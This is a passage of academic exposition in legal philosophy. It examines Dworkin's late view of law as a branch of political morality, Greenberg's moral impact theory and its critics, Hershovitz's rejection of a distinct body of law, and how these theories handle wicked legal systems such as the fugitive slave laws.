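If incommensurability were common, and a fifth of the hard cases in a country's highest court had no right answer, neither party in those cases would have a right to win, and the judges would have the strong discretion that Dworkin denied. The rights thesis would then be false of a substantial part of the court's work.

A default rule would not rescue the thesis, because it would determine who wins without settling whether the contract is valid. Suppose the law provided that a claimant loses unless she has the better case, on the ground that the state should not use force against someone without sufficient reason. If the arguments about Tom's contract were tied or incommensurable, he would lose a suit to enforce it. But he would also lose if he had already paid Tim and sued to get his money back because the contract was invalid. The court would in effect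 treat the same contract as invalid in the first lawsuit and valid in the second.

Dworkin's claim that morality is among the grounds of law does not depend on how many cases have right answers. Moral principles might leave some legal questions open, as social facts do on Hart's theory, and still settle many others. They could explain why a murderer may not inherit, or why a council's vote creates a duty not to park. A judge in an open case would also have to consider the relevant principles, since they may rule out all but two of the possible decisions.

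She would usually also have to write the same kind of opinion, because she cannot know in advance that her case is one of the open ones. David McNamee and Stephen Macedo, also in the collection by Griffin and colleagues, extend the right answer thesis from judges to all public officials, including citizens, and regard it as pragmatically useful. A judge who assumes there is an answer has a reason to keep looking after the arguments first seem balanced, and may find a consideration she had missed. But if she finds nothing and must still decide, the assumption may lead her to tell the losing party that he had a duty all along, when the better explanation is that the law did not settle the matter.

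## Dworkin's late view of law as a branch of political morality

In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Dworkin said that he had at first defended interpretivism within a mistaken picture of law and morality. The title alludes to an old saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing, which for Dworkin was that values support one another. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book identifies three central principles: moral judgments are independent, moral values form a unity, and moral values are interpretive. Chapter 19, only 16 pages long, fits law into this scheme.

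### The two-systems picture

Dworkin used the term "two-systems picture" for the view that law and morality are separate collections of norms. On this view, each community has its own law, most of which people make through decisions that could have gone differently, while morality applies to everyone and isn't made by anyone.

Anyone who accepts this picture will ask how the two collections are connected. Positivists answer that the law depends only on what the community accepts as law, while interpretivists answer that it also includes the principles that best justify the enacted rules. Dworkin wrote that he had defended this form of interpretivism when he began, more than forty years earlier, but he came to think that the question itself was flawed.

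### No neutral standpoint

Dworkin argued that the two-systems picture fails because it leaves no neutral standpoint from which to decide how law and morality are connected.

An interpretivist can take Judge Earl's opinion in *Riggs* as evidence that the maxim against profiting from one's own wrong was already part of New York's law. A positivist can say that Earl went outside the law and changed it. If the two sides read every case differently, reading more cases will not settle what morality contributes to the law. Dworkin argued that we need a theory of how to read legal materials, and such a theory already includes a position on that question.

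One could instead ask whether a community would be more just if its judges used moral principles to find the law. But a positivist can reply that the answer shows only what the law should be. On this view, if it would be better for courts to disinherit murderers, New York has a reason to change its law. Dworkin concluded that people who argue from justice assume that the law depends on what is just, which is what they need to prove.

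Positivists can also try to avoid both starting points by describing the concept of law, or the practice of officials, from outside. Dworkin replied that this would work only if lawyers shared criteria for applying the concept, and he had argued in *Law's Empire* that they do not. The charge of circularity therefore depends on his earlier argument about disagreement and shares its weaknesses. A positivist has non-moral grounds for his theory if he thinks the rule of recognition is a fact about what officials do, whatever lawyers mean by "law".

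Benjamin Zipursky, an American legal scholar, raises other objections in *Jurisprudence in Justice for Hedgehogs*. He points out that even if Dworkin's argument succeeded, it would show only that people who accept the two-systems picture cannot decide between positivism and interpretivism, and the picture might still be correct. He also argues that lawyers can identify law without first having a theory of it, just as we can recognize a butterfly without a theory of butterflies. Dworkin himself relied on this kind of knowledge when he argued from *Riggs*.

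An interpretivist can answer that recognizing something as law does not tell us what makes it law. Everyone agrees that a valid parking ordinance is law, but they disagree about why. This answer also weakens Dworkin's charge, because people who accept the two-systems picture can likewise start from agreed examples and ask which theory explains them best, without assuming the answer. The case for Dworkin's late view therefore depends more on how well his replacement for that picture works than on that charge.

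### A family's past rulings

Dworkin replaced the two systems with one, which he pictured as a tree. In this tree, law is a branch of political morality, which concerns how a community should use its collective power. Political morality is in turn a branch of personal morality, which concerns how people should treat one another. Dworkin expected many readers to find this absurd, because it seems to imply that a community's law is always exactly what it should be. He used the example of a family to show that this does not follow.

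Dworkin imagines a daughter who promised to take her brother to a concert but would now rather take a friend. Her parents think she should keep her word, and they have to decide whether to make her. He asks whether that is enough to justify forcing her, or whether it also matters how they have used their authority in the past.

Suppose that last year the brother broke a promise to her, and the parents refused to get involved. She can now object that it would be unfair to force her to keep hers. The parents have to decide whether the two cases are alike, since the brother may have been too young then to understand what he was promising. If the father made the earlier decision alone, the mother has to consider whether it binds her too. If both parents have come to take promises more seriously, they may have to leave this one unenforced and announce that they will enforce promises from now on.

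Dworkin said that parents who answer such questions construct a special morality for the use of force within their family, and that it changes as they make new rulings. He called the principles that give past rulings this effect "structuring principles", and his examples were fair play, fair notice and a fair distribution of authority. These are moral principles, but they may require the parents to follow a decision they regret. It can then be true that the daughter ought to keep her promise, that her parents may not force her to, and that they should have ruled differently last year. Dworkin thought the difference between what the law is and what it ought to be could arise within morality in the same way.

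Waldron compares the effect of past political decisions with that of promises. Making a promise changes what someone ought to do now, and nobody could work out that change without knowing about the promise. Similarly, a court may have a duty to compensate an injured guest only because of earlier decisions in favor of customers. On this view, law is the part of morality that deals with the effects of past political decisions.

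Dworkin thought the two-systems picture had led philosophers to argue about the content of laws and neglect the process by which communities make them. When he studied law in England, teachers treated the supremacy of Parliament as a plain fact about the legal system. But in the seventeenth century the judge Edward Coke had claimed that people have natural rights that limit Parliament's power, and the growing importance of human rights has made Parliament's supremacy controversial again. Hart's chain of validity ended with the rule that what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Dworkin asked what justifies that rule, and thought the answer could affect how far Parliament's power extends.

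### Rights enforceable on demand

Many political rights are not legal rights. Dworkin distinguished the two by whether people are entitled to have a right enforced when they ask for it. In a passage quoted in *Dworkin and Unjust Law* (Dyzenhaus, 2022), he called legal rights "properly enforceable on demand through adjudicative and coercive institutions", without further lawmaking.

The buyer of a faulty phone has a legal right to a repair or replacement because she can go to court and demand one. Children may have a political right to public education, but if the legislature has not created a public school system, they cannot simply ask a court to enforce it. Dworkin called this a legislative right, meaning a right that the community use its lawmaking powers in a certain way. His test includes the word "properly" because the buyer keeps her legal right even if a court wrongly turns her away.

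The test also excludes duties that result only indirectly from what institutions do. Crummey (2022), in *One-System Integrity and the Legal Domain of Morality*, gives the example of a government relaxing its Covid-19 restrictions on visits to care homes. Someone may then have had a moral duty to visit his grandmother, but no principle behind earlier court decisions would justify a judge ordering him to go.

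Mark Greenberg, who also thinks legal duties are moral duties, objects that the test is circular. A theory of law should explain why courts may enforce legal rights, but Dworkin defines legal rights as the ones courts may enforce. Crummey answers by reading the test together with *Law's Empire*. A person who wins in court can call on the state to use force against someone, and integrity requires the state to use force on the same principles for everyone. Integrity therefore explains which rights courts should enforce without assuming that they are legal rights. This is a good answer, but it makes the test depend on the argument for integrity, which has its own gaps.

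Other critics think the test leaves out too much. Lawrence Sager, an American constitutional scholar, argues that the United States Constitution creates some legal rights that courts decline to enforce fully. The Fourteenth Amendment gives Congress the power to enforce its guarantees, and Sager thinks Congress can uphold some that judges should not. Hasan Dindjer makes a similar objection about duties that courts refuse to adjudicate, such as some that governments owe in armed conflict.

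Crummey illustrates Dindjer's point with a 1984 case about GCHQ, a British intelligence agency whose staff the government had barred from joining trade unions. The House of Lords held that courts could review the type of power the government had used, but declined to do so in this case because of national security. Crummey thinks we can say that the staff had a legal right to review that the court did not enforce, or just as well that they had no such right in those circumstances. He accepts that the rights Sager describes may be real and important, but thinks little depends on whether we call them legal.

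Crummey's reply about labels is reasonable if everyone agrees about who owes what to whom. It is less helpful to an official who wants to know whether the Constitution already binds her when no court will enforce it. She could accept that she has a serious political duty and still want to know whether it is a duty under the Constitution or only a reason to change the law.

### Do social facts return?

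The test refers to courts and legislation, so applying it requires knowing which institutions a community has. This matters for international law, on which Dworkin published one paper, discussed in *Legal Interpretivism Beyond the State* (Green 2014). Dworkin observed in that paper that within a country we can tell courts, which have the power and responsibility to enforce rights on demand, from legislatures, which do not. He added that international institutions had this structure only in a rudimentary form. States generally have to consent before an international court can hear a case against them.

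Dworkin therefore asked his readers to imagine a court with effective sanctions and jurisdiction over every nation, and to consider which rights it should enforce. Green thinks this can be read as an admission that Dworkin's method needs compulsory courts to get started. He also argues that the result is a proposal for reform, not an interpretation of existing international law.

Political morality cannot mark off law by itself, because we need some prior idea of what a court is. Dworkin's imaginary example stipulates the court that a national legal system has in fact. A positivist may conclude that social facts therefore determine the boundaries of law. But Dworkin denied only that law depends ultimately on social facts alone. Facts about institutions can establish that a community has a court, while moral principles determine which rights the court should enforce and how far its authority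 extends.

### What changed from *Law's Empire*

Waldron (2013), in *Jurisprudence for Hedgehogs*, calls Dworkin's late view "a bolder and more radical claim" than his earlier one. Dworkin had earlier claimed that moral facts help make statements of law true. That allows law and morality to be different things, just as the weather helps make a harvest good without being part of it. In 2011 Dworkin claimed that law is itself part of morality.

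How large a change this was depends on how one reads his earlier books. *Dworkin in His Best Light* (2024) points out that Dworkin regarded *Justice for Hedgehogs* as a "supplement" to *Law's Empire*, not a "substitute for" it, and defends his account against the standard story that the later book broke with the earlier one. Crummey cites Hillary Nye's argument that Dworkin's theory was a one-system view all along, because he thought claims about what law really is, like claims about what morality really is, have to come from within the practice of arguing about them. The idea was not new in 2011, since Dworkin had suggested in *Justice in Robes* (2006) that we might treat legal theory as a special part of political morality. But this does not show that he held it when he wrote *Law's Empire*. Zipursky thinks he did not, because the interpretivism Dworkin describes as part of the old picture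 closely resembles the theory in that book.

Dworkin's late view is closer to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls pure interpretivism than to hybrid interpretivism, because if law is a branch of morality, there is no separate set of announced rules for morality to improve.

Integrity nearly disappears from the argument. Waldron finds only a brief allusion to it in chapter 19 and a mention in an endnote. The parents in the family example defer to their past rulings for reasons of fairness, whereas *Law's Empire* treated fairness and integrity as separate virtues that can conflict. This is partly a change of vocabulary, since Dworkin had used "fairness" in "Hard Cases" for something close to what he later called integrity.

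But the omission also leaves unexplained why a court should follow the principle behind an old decision that it thinks wrong and on which nobody has relied. Fair notice, which explains why the parents should not surprise their daughter, does not answer this question. *Law's Empire* tried to answer it with its account of a community of principle. Waldron regards the omission as a missed opportunity, because if law is part of morality, Dworkin should have argued that morality requires integrity in a society whose members disagree about justice. Crummey combines the two books and tries to draw that argument from the earlier one.

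### Is law still distinct?

Dindjer's main criticism of one-system views is that legal duties and moral duties often differ. Suppose an experienced driver comes to a red light on a deserted country road and can see that nobody is in danger. She seems to have a legal duty to wait, but Dindjer doubts that she always has a moral one. If she has a legal duty but no moral duty, then not every legal duty is a moral duty.

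Crummey replies that this begs the question. Moral duties depend on the circumstances, so if legal duties are moral duties, they do too, and the driver may have no legal duty to wait on this occasion. He thinks intuitions about such a theoretical matter count for little. But Dworkin built his theory on how lawyers argue, and few lawyers would tell this driver that the law allows her to go. A better reply is that the state may fairly fine her, because drivers know the rule and the police cannot investigate how safe each road was. Yet if it is fair to fine people who did nothing morally wrong, a fair fine does not prove that they had a moral duty. Dworkin would have to add that drivers owe it to one another to accept the same rule, even when breaking it would harm nobody.

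Liam Murphy, a legal philosopher at New York University, worries that people need to know what the law is before they can decide how to act. Lewis Kornhauser replies that people can still read the statutes, predict what officials will do and judge how they themselves ought to act. That may be enough for most practical purposes, but Kornhauser's reply gives up the ordinary idea that the law can forbid something it ought to allow. Dworkin's family example keeps that idea, because the parents can regret a ruling and still be bound by it.

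Zipursky fears that Dworkin's constitutional arguments lose the distinction between what is morally best and what the law requires. In discussing *Heller*, the 2008 case about private firearms, Dworkin treated the importance of the framers' actions and beliefs about guns as ultimately a moral question. Zipursky thinks this leaves a critic unable to accept Dworkin's moral conclusion and still ask whether it is the right legal decision. Dworkin could answer that the critic can still distinguish what gun laws would be best from what the Court should enforce, given the Constitution and its history. Both questions are moral, but they may have different answers.

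Zipursky prefers to keep law and morality as two sets of norms while treating arguments about them as a single web. A moral claim can then support a legal one, as Earl's maxim did in *Riggs*, without law being a part of morality. This view is closer to how lawyers ordinarily speak, and it does not require showing that every legal duty is a moral duty. But unlike the one-system view, it does not explain why a moral claim should count as evidence about something that is not itself moral.

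## The moral impact theory of law

Like Dworkin, the American legal philosopher Greenberg held that legal duties are moral duties, but he argued for this view differently. In 2004 he argued that what officials say and do cannot by itself settle what the law is. In 2014 he proposed the moral impact theory, which holds that the law is the change that legal institutions make, in the proper way, to people's moral obligations.

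### Why official practice is not enough

Greenberg (2005), in *On Practices and the Law*, summarizes the argument he had made the year before in *How Facts Make Law*. If contracts for the sale of land have to be in writing, something must make this true, and part of what makes it true is what legislators and judges have said, done and thought. Greenberg calls such facts law practices. His argument that they are not enough has three premises:

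- Law practices help to determine what the law is.
- Whatever determines the law must make it intelligible, to a rational person, why the law is one way and not another.
- Law practices cannot do this alone, because they cannot settle how they themselves bear on the law.

He concludes that something else must help determine the law, and that facts about values are the best candidates. Democracy and fairness, for example, could explain why the decisions of elected legislators affect what the law is.

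Nearly everyone accepts the first premise. Greenberg explains the second by contrasting law with painting. A small change in the paint may turn a clumsy picture into an elegant one, and perhaps nobody could explain why to a rational Martian who had no aesthetic sense. But when a legislature rewords a statute and the law changes as a result, he thinks there must be a reason why the new wording had that effect. He does not mean that the law itself must be reasonable. He also leaves open, at this stage, whether the reason must be moral, so positivists can accept the premise too.

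An invented example illustrates the third premise. Suppose a statute of 2020 requires southbound drivers to give way on single-lane bridges. Courts have fined many southbound drivers who did not, and the judges always said that they were applying the ordinary meaning of the words. Compare two accounts of how a statute affects the law:

- *Straight*: a statute creates the duties that its words ordinarily express.
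- *Bent*: a statute creates those duties until the end of 2029, and the opposite duties from then on.

Both accounts match every decision so far, but they differ on who must give way in 2030. The judges' remarks about ordinary meaning do not rule out the bent account, because those remarks are also law practices, and someone who accepts the bent account can say that the remarks also lose their usual effect after 2029. A new statute requiring courts to follow ordinary meaning would face the same problem. We reject the bent account partly on grounds of fairness, because the date gives no reason to reverse drivers' duties and people who read the statute would have no warning of the change.

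A positivist may reply that this puzzle arises outside law too. Any set of examples fits countless rules, yet children learn to add without consulting moral principles, and officials would likewise all go on applying the bridge statute in the same way in 2030. This is a good answer to the bent account, which no official would follow, but it helps less when officials disagree about how statutes affect the law, as Burger and Powell did in the snail darter case.

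### Positivist replies

The philosopher Ram Neta replied to Greenberg that facts about what people do and think can explain every kind of norm. In his example, John promises Alice $400 to mow the lawn, and she mows it. Neta tried to explain, without mentioning any fact about values, why John would be wrong to break his promise. Greenberg answered that Neta assumed that people's desires justify the actions they motivate, which is itself a claim about what justifies what.

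Enrique Villanueva suggested that the meaning of a legal text could be a reason for the law to have matching content. Greenberg, in *Reasons without values?*, rejects this. The meaning of the bridge statute's words, for example, explains what the law would be if it followed meaning, but not why it should follow meaning rather than, say, what the legislators hoped to achieve.

Positivists can do better by starting from the nature of legal institutions. Shapiro, for example, treats law as a kind of social planning. Someone who understands what a plan is can see why it settles what to do even if it is not a very good plan, so we can understand a statute's effect without appealing to its moral merit. But planners' words may not match their aims, and the idea of a plan does not determine which to follow when they differ. To settle that, Shapiro would again have to rely on the purposes of the system's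 designers.

In *Law-determination as Grounding*, Chilovi and Pavlakos describe law's dependence on more basic facts as grounding, the general relation that holds when one thing exists in virtue of another. They argue that Greenberg's demand for reasons is not an objection to this view. The view need not favor positivism, because moral facts could be among the grounds.

Berman (2022), in *How Practices Make Principles, and How Principles Make Rules*, develops his earlier defense of legal principles into a theory he calls principled positivism. In this theory, practices support principles, which in turn determine rules. For example, official practice might support one principle that statutes take effect according to their ordinary meaning and another that people may rely on what officials tell them. Together, these principles would determine what drivers must do if a road sign contradicts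 the bridge statute.

This gives positivists a way to explain why a statute has the effect it does. But practice still has to determine which principles exist and how much weight each has. If Greenberg's second premise is correct, he can ask why the practice supports these principles and weights rather than others that fit it equally well. Berman's theory is therefore a fuller answer to Dworkin's claim that positivism has no room for principles than to Greenberg's argument.

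### The standard picture

Lawyers usually take for granted that when an authority issues a text, such as a statute, the text's ordinary meaning thereby becomes part of the law. Greenberg (2016), in *The Moral Impact Theory, the Dependence View, and Natural Law*, calls this the standard picture. He thinks most people who hold this view have never stated it. It is a substantial claim, because the meaning of a text is information, while the law consists of obligations, rights and powers. Some norms, such as those of morality, are also not created by any text.

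A text can also have more than one kind of meaning. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), Smith had offered to trade a gun for cocaine. A federal statute increased the penalty for anyone who "uses" a firearm in a drug-trafficking crime. Trading a gun is a way of using it, so the words covered what Smith did. But Congress plausibly meant to punish people who use guns as weapons. The standard picture does not settle which of these meanings became law.

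Lawyers often appeal to democracy or fairness to choose between the kinds of meaning a statute can have. Greenberg argues that this already departs from the standard picture. If moral reasons determine which kind of meaning counts, they might also give a statute an effect that matches none of its meanings.

A positivist could answer that official practice determines which kind of meaning counts. Greenberg replies that American judges have not settled on one kind, and that many also consider consequences and values. He concludes that Hart's theory and the standard picture cannot both be true of American law. This seems right about cases like Smith's, but the different kinds of meaning usually lead to the same result. A positivist can say that the law is settled when they do and unsettled otherwise. She then has to accept that the law did not determine Smith's sentence until the Supreme Court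 decided his case.

### What legal institutions change

Greenberg set out his alternative in 2014, in *The moral impact theory of law*. He uses the term "moral profile" for all of people's moral obligations, rights and powers. Legislatures, courts and agencies change the moral profile by changing circumstances, such as what people expect of one another. The law is the part of the moral profile that legal institutions create "in the legally proper way".

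These are genuine obligations, which Greenberg contrasts with paper obligations. A sociologist who says that Jews are obligated not to eat meat with milk may only be reporting what Judaism treats as an obligation, without taking a view on whether they really are obligated. Many people think of legal duties in the same way. On their view, a duty to file a tax return by April 15 exists because American legal practice recognizes one. On Greenberg's theory, there is a legal duty to file only if people really ought to file. *Mark Greenberg on Legal Positivism* suggests that this connection between legal obligations and good reasons for action may attract even people with positivist sympathies.

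The theory fits Greenberg's view that a legal system, by its nature, is supposed to improve our moral situation. Even without law, people have a duty to help others, but they often have no duty to join any particular scheme for doing so, because one person's effort achieves little unless others join in. Morality is also vague about what someone owes for breaking a promise or how severely to punish a thief. Legal institutions can settle such matters.

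For Greenberg, legal duties also include existing duties that legal institutions alter or reinforce. He includes these because murder was wrong before any legislature prohibited it, so it may seem that no legislature created the legal duty not to murder. A criminal statute may make a duty more precise, set a punishment for breaking it, or add democratic reasons for complying.

### A rule for narrow bridges

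Before the bridge statute is passed, two drivers who meet at the single-lane bridge have a duty not to cause a collision, but neither has a duty to let the other go first. The statute then requires southbound drivers to give way, officials put up signs, and the police start fining drivers who don't comply. Northbound drivers now expect southbound drivers to wait. A southbound driver who doesn't wait may cause a crash, takes advantage of those who do, and disregards her elected representatives' decision. Together, these reasons give her a moral duty to wait, and on Greenberg's theory that moral duty is her legal duty.

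In this case the duty matches the text, but it may not always. Greenberg describes a case in which a statute clearly sets out one scheme but most people come to follow a slightly different one, perhaps because an influential company misread the statute. Suppose the publisher of the main drivers' handbook misreads the bridge statute, and nearly everyone learns that the driver going downhill gives way. At most bridges this makes no difference, but at a few the road slopes down toward the north. Democratic reasons still favor the statute's scheme, but safety favors the handbook's, and so does fairness to drivers who are doing their part in the scheme people actually follow. If the reasons for the handbook's scheme are stronger, Greenberg's theory implies that northbound drivers have a legal duty to give way at those bridges.

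Many lawyers would say instead that the handbook is wrong about the law and that drivers who relied on it have a good excuse. Greenberg replies that we can already talk about the meaning of the text, so we do not need the term "legal obligation" for it. But this makes the publisher's mistake harder to describe. A publisher that noticed the mistake would normally say that it had misstated the law. On Greenberg's theory, it misstated what the legislature had decided, and the handbook became correct about the law once enough people followed it.

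The theory does not require judges to weigh every value whenever they read a statute. Greenberg distinguishes what determines the law at the most fundamental level from what determines it in everyday practice. In a country where people rely heavily on the wording of statutes, fairness and democracy might support giving every statute its ordinary meaning, and judges there could rightly follow the standard picture. The theory also explains how the correct way to read a statute can differ between countries, since people's expectations and the design of their institutions differ.

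### How the theory departs from Dworkin's

In *Law's Empire*, a judge looks for the principles that best justify what institutions have done, while Greenberg's judge asks what people owe one another as a result of those actions. Greenberg uses the image of a river, with law upstream of the institutions' actions in Dworkin's theory and downstream of them in his own.

Suppose the principle that best justifies a legislature's past decisions about distribution is that people should be rewarded for their effort. John has worked extremely hard but produced little because he had a poor education. Jill has worked less hard, produced more and has greater needs. As Greenberg reads Dworkin, John should receive more because the principle implies it. On the moral impact theory, we would first have to ask whether the legislature made those decisions democratically, how people understood them and whether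 anyone relied on them, and the answers might not favor John.

The two theories also treat *Smith* differently. On Greenberg's reading, Dworkin's judge finds that two principles fit the statute about equally well, one covering any use of a gun and the other only its use as a weapon, and then chooses the morally better one. Greenberg objects that judges generally may not choose a reading because it would make a better rule. His own judge asks how enacting this text affected people's obligations. This contrast is somewhat too sharp, because Hercules also considers the public record and public opinion when he reads a statute, and he might think that fair warning matters more in a criminal case than having the best rule about guns.

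The theories differ more clearly about bad decisions. Greenberg imagines a philosophy department that has divided its resources unfairly and now faces a similar choice. The first decision may affect what is fair now, for example because people have formed expectations, but that does not mean the department should act again on whatever principle best justified that decision. Dworkin accepted that the law could sometimes be too immoral to enforce, because the principles that best justify a bad record may themselves be bad. On the moral impact theory, past decisions count only to the extent that they change what people ought to do. The theory therefore avoids Alexander and Kress's objection to Dworkin's legal principles, that judges would have to repeat moral mistakes. But, as on Dworkin's late view, judges should follow mistaken precedents that nobody has relied on only if integrity is a genuine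 moral demand.

If we read Dworkin as a pure interpretivist, his theory is close to Greenberg's, because both concern the moral difference that past decisions make now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as common ground. It says Greenberg focuses on the fact that institutions can change what we owe one another, while interpretivists focus on identifying the principles that give institutions this power.

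### Duties to resist and repair

Governments create many moral duties that nobody would call legal duties. If a government orders people to harm a minority, those people may acquire a duty to disobey and to shelter members of the minority. A legal institution's actions created that duty, so it would be a legal duty under a simple version of the theory.

Greenberg excludes such duties by appealing to what law is for. If law is supposed to improve the moral situation, an institution that creates duties by making the situation worse is creating them in a defective way, which he calls paradoxical. Creating duties this way may occasionally do some good, for instance by provoking a revolution, but it is still defective, just as a leaky heart valve is defective even if it might help the heart circulate blood better in some unusual condition.

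The same measure can create both legal duties and duties that are not legal. Proposition 13, a 1978 California ballot measure, restricted property taxes. Greenberg thinks it made the moral situation worse and may have given people a duty to try to repeal it, though not a legal one. It also created legal duties about how to assess property for tax.

This exclusion may go too far. Suppose the police imprison an innocent man, and the state owes him compensation. The duty exists because an institution made things worse, yet a court may well treat it as legal. Greenberg could say that the duty comes from an earlier act, such as the adoption of a constitution that protects liberty, and that the wrongful imprisonment only triggered it. That is plausible where there is such an act. Otherwise, he has to say either that the man has no legal claim or that some duties to repair the state's wrongs are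 legal.

Other duties are too remote from what institutions do to count as legal. If you promise to help a friend with her tax return, you have a duty that would not exist without the tax system, but it is not a legal duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Albert, a business owner whom a new statute requires to buy more expensive health insurance for his employees. He may then owe it to his family to spend less on himself. An interpretivist can say that only the duty to buy insurance is legal, because consistency in principle requires the state to enforce that duty and not the other.

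Greenberg says that he does not have a complete account of the legally proper way. *The Impact of Moral Impact (Part I)* suggests that there may be one general way in which institutions properly create legal duties, so nobody would need a list of separate ways. Greenberg has also considered an enforcement test, under which a moral duty is legal if legal institutions may, other things being equal, enforce it because of how it arose from their actions. This would exclude your promise to your friend and Albert's duty to his family. But the test relies mainly on the phrase "how it arose", which still needs explaining.

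### Does the law come before its moral effects?

*In Defense of the Standard Picture*, by Bill Watson, argues that the standard picture explains more than the moral impact theory does. The bridge statute shows why someone might think so. A southbound driver who is asked why she expects other drivers to follow the new scheme will probably say that it is now the law. On this explanation, the legal duty comes first. People learn about it and expect others to comply, and these expectations help to create a moral duty. The legal duty cannot help to create the moral duty if the two are identical, as the moral impact theory holds.

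Greenberg can reply that the driver needs to know only that the legislature passed a text, that the police will enforce it and that most people will comply. None of this assumes that a legal duty already exists. He can also accept that many people comply because they believe the text has made law, since that belief affects their conduct whether or not it is true. This avoids the circularity, but it means that statutes often create law partly because people accept a mistaken theory of how statutes do so.

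A more practical objection, made in *Argument and the "Moral Impact" Theory of the Law*, is that officials cannot resolve every moral controversy, so it is not practicable to make the content of the law depend on their ability to do so. Greenberg could answer that his theory is about what makes something law, not about how judges should find it, so judges might do better in practice by following the text. The theory still implies that a judge who follows the text perfectly can be wrong about the law because she is wrong about democracy or fairness.

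### Is there a body of law to find?

Scott Hershovitz, an American legal philosopher, goes further than Greenberg. In *The End of Jurisprudence* (2015), he rejects an assumption shared by both sides in the debate between Hart and Dworkin, that legal practice creates distinctively legal rights and obligations. The two sides argue about what determines the content of those rights and obligations. Hershovitz returned to the subject in his book *Law Is a Moral Practice* (2023).

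According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hershovitz thinks that lawyers do not need the idea of a body of law containing all and only the legal rights and duties in force. The actions of legislatures and courts have many consequences, some moral and some prudential. We can call some of them "legal" when it is useful to show where a duty came from or who may enforce it. In the bridge case, a southbound driver owes it to others to wait, she has a selfish reason to avoid a fine, and the police may be entitled to give her one. Hershovitz thinks that once we know all this, there is no further question about what the law really is. He therefore has less need than Greenberg for an account of the legally proper way.

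Schaus's *How To Think About Law as Morality* (2015) treats Greenberg and Hershovitz as allies because both take legal rights and duties to be moral ones that institutions have triggered. Like Dworkin's theory, their shared view can explain how Burger and Powell could really disagree in the snail darter case even if judges have no settled convention for reading statutes. However, neither judge presented the dispute as a moral one.

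*Whither Jurisprudence* (2015) agrees with Hershovitz that the debate between Hart and Dworkin should no longer be central, but points out that jurisprudence has always dealt with other questions too. Lawyers also sometimes need the boundary that Hershovitz thinks we can do without. Many appeal courts can reconsider a lower court's rulings on law but must accept most of its findings of fact, so they have to decide which questions are legal. Hershovitz can reply that "legal" here is a label for the questions an appeal court may reopen, and that lawyers may draw the line elsewhere for other purposes. This reply works well for dividing tasks between courts, but it is less satisfying when an official has sworn to uphold the law and wants to know what she has promised to uphold.

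## Wicked legal systems

American judges who opposed slavery before the Civil War had to ask what they had promised to uphold when they swore an oath to the Constitution. It provided that a slave who escaped to another state "shall be delivered up" to the owner. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made owners' claims easy to enforce by letting a federal commissioner decide a case without a jury, on the owner's sworn evidence, and by barring the alleged slave from testifying. The commissioner earned ten dollars if he sent the person back and five if he did not.

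Dworkin's theory seems to face a dilemma about such statutes. It holds that law follows from the best justification of institutional history. If the history of slavery has a justification, the owner's legal right had some moral force. If it has none, the Act was not law, which seems false, since Congress passed the Act, courts applied it and marshals sent people back into slavery under it. The same problem arises for Nazi Germany and apartheid South Africa. As Donelson and Hannikainen (2020) observe in *Fuller and the Folk*, scholars are often drawn to positivism because they think such regimes had laws, though unjust ones. Dyzenhaus points out that a positivist judge can call a law valid but too unjust to apply.

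The dilemma is most serious for pure interpretivism, which holds that whatever makes a right legal also gives it moral force. A pure interpretivist therefore can't say, as Hart can, that the owner had a legal right while leaving open whether anyone had a moral reason to respect it.

### Legal grounds for refusing

Dworkin gave his first answer in a 1975 review of *Justice Accused*, Robert Cover's history of antislavery judges. Joseph Story of the United States Supreme Court and Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, thought slavery was wrong but enforced the fugitive slave laws because they believed they had no legal choice. Dworkin thought they had overlooked part of the law. He found three conceptions in the structure of the Constitution that counted against the fugitive slave laws: one of individual freedom that opposed slavery, one of fair procedure that condemned the hearings,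 and one of federalism that let Massachusetts supervise the capture of people on its own territory. He considered these principles more central to American law than the compromises over slavery, and concluded that judges had legal grounds for refusing to send people back.

At least one court did refuse to apply the Act. In 1854 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held it unconstitutional, partly because it denied alleged fugitives a jury trial, but the United States Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1859.

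Dworkin's argument about procedure is his strongest. A judge could accept the Fugitive Slave Clause and still hold that a jury must decide whether the person in court was an escaped slave. But an owner with good evidence might win before an honest jury. To free someone who had plainly escaped, the judge would have to set aside the clause. Dworkin's idea of local priority makes this difficult, because the law closest to the dispute strongly favored owners.

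In a reply to critics in the 1978 edition of *Taking Rights Seriously*, Dworkin allowed that some legal rights may be too unjust to enforce. He added that a judge asked to enforce such a right might have to lie about what the law was, since resigning would usually help nobody.

### Judge Siegfried

Some regimes may have no better principles for a judge to find. *Law's Empire* deals with them by distinguishing two senses of "law". In a preinterpretive sense, Nazi Germany had law, because it had the statutes, courts and police that people recognize as a legal system before asking what could justify it. Someone who says the Nazis had no law may be using the word in an interpretive sense, to mean that nothing in those practices justified the use of force. Dworkin thought people would understand both remarks in context and need not choose between them.

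He then imagined Judge Siegfried, who must decide a hard case in a wicked system. An outsider can work out which principles would seem best to someone who accepted the system, just as one can interpret a practice of bowing to nobles without thinking that nobles deserve it. But this interpretation does not settle what Siegfried should do. If his system's practices cannot justify any coercion, he should ignore its statutes and precedents when he can get away with it, and otherwise limit the injustice however he can.

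Parts of a wicked legal system may still deserve respect. Suppose a grocer sues a wholesaler who took his money and never delivered the flour. The grocer may have a right to win because both men relied on ordinary contract law, even if the same court also enforces racial laws.

Dworkin also applied his distinction between the grounds and the force of law to wicked legal systems. He thought that law generally justifies coercion, but that this justification can fail or be outweighed. Siegfried might therefore decide that a statute is law but that he should not enforce it.

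Hart answered in his postscript that the preinterpretive sense concedes the positivist's case, because it lets people identify a wicked regime's law without a moral judgment. Dworkin could reply that this sense identifies only the material for interpretation and leaves open what rights anyone has. However, when historians write that German law from 1935 forbade marriages between Jews and citizens "of German blood", they are describing the content of that law and the rights people had under it. Dworkin could treat this as a report of how German judges would have interpreted their own practice. But social facts make such a report true, so Hart seems right about this way of speaking.

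### The least odious principle

In *Essays on Bentham* (1982), Hart attacked the claim that the best justification of a legal system always has some moral force. If every principle that fits an evil body of law is itself evil, a judge can still pick out the least odious, but Hart denied that this principle justifies anything. The fact that torturing an innocent man before killing him would be worse does not partly justify killing him without torture. The least odious principle therefore does not create even a prima facie right, meaning one that holds unless something outweighs it.

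The objection applies easily to slavery. A principle that owners may recapture slaves but must not beat them is less odious than one that lets owners do as they like, though it still gives no owner a claim to another person.

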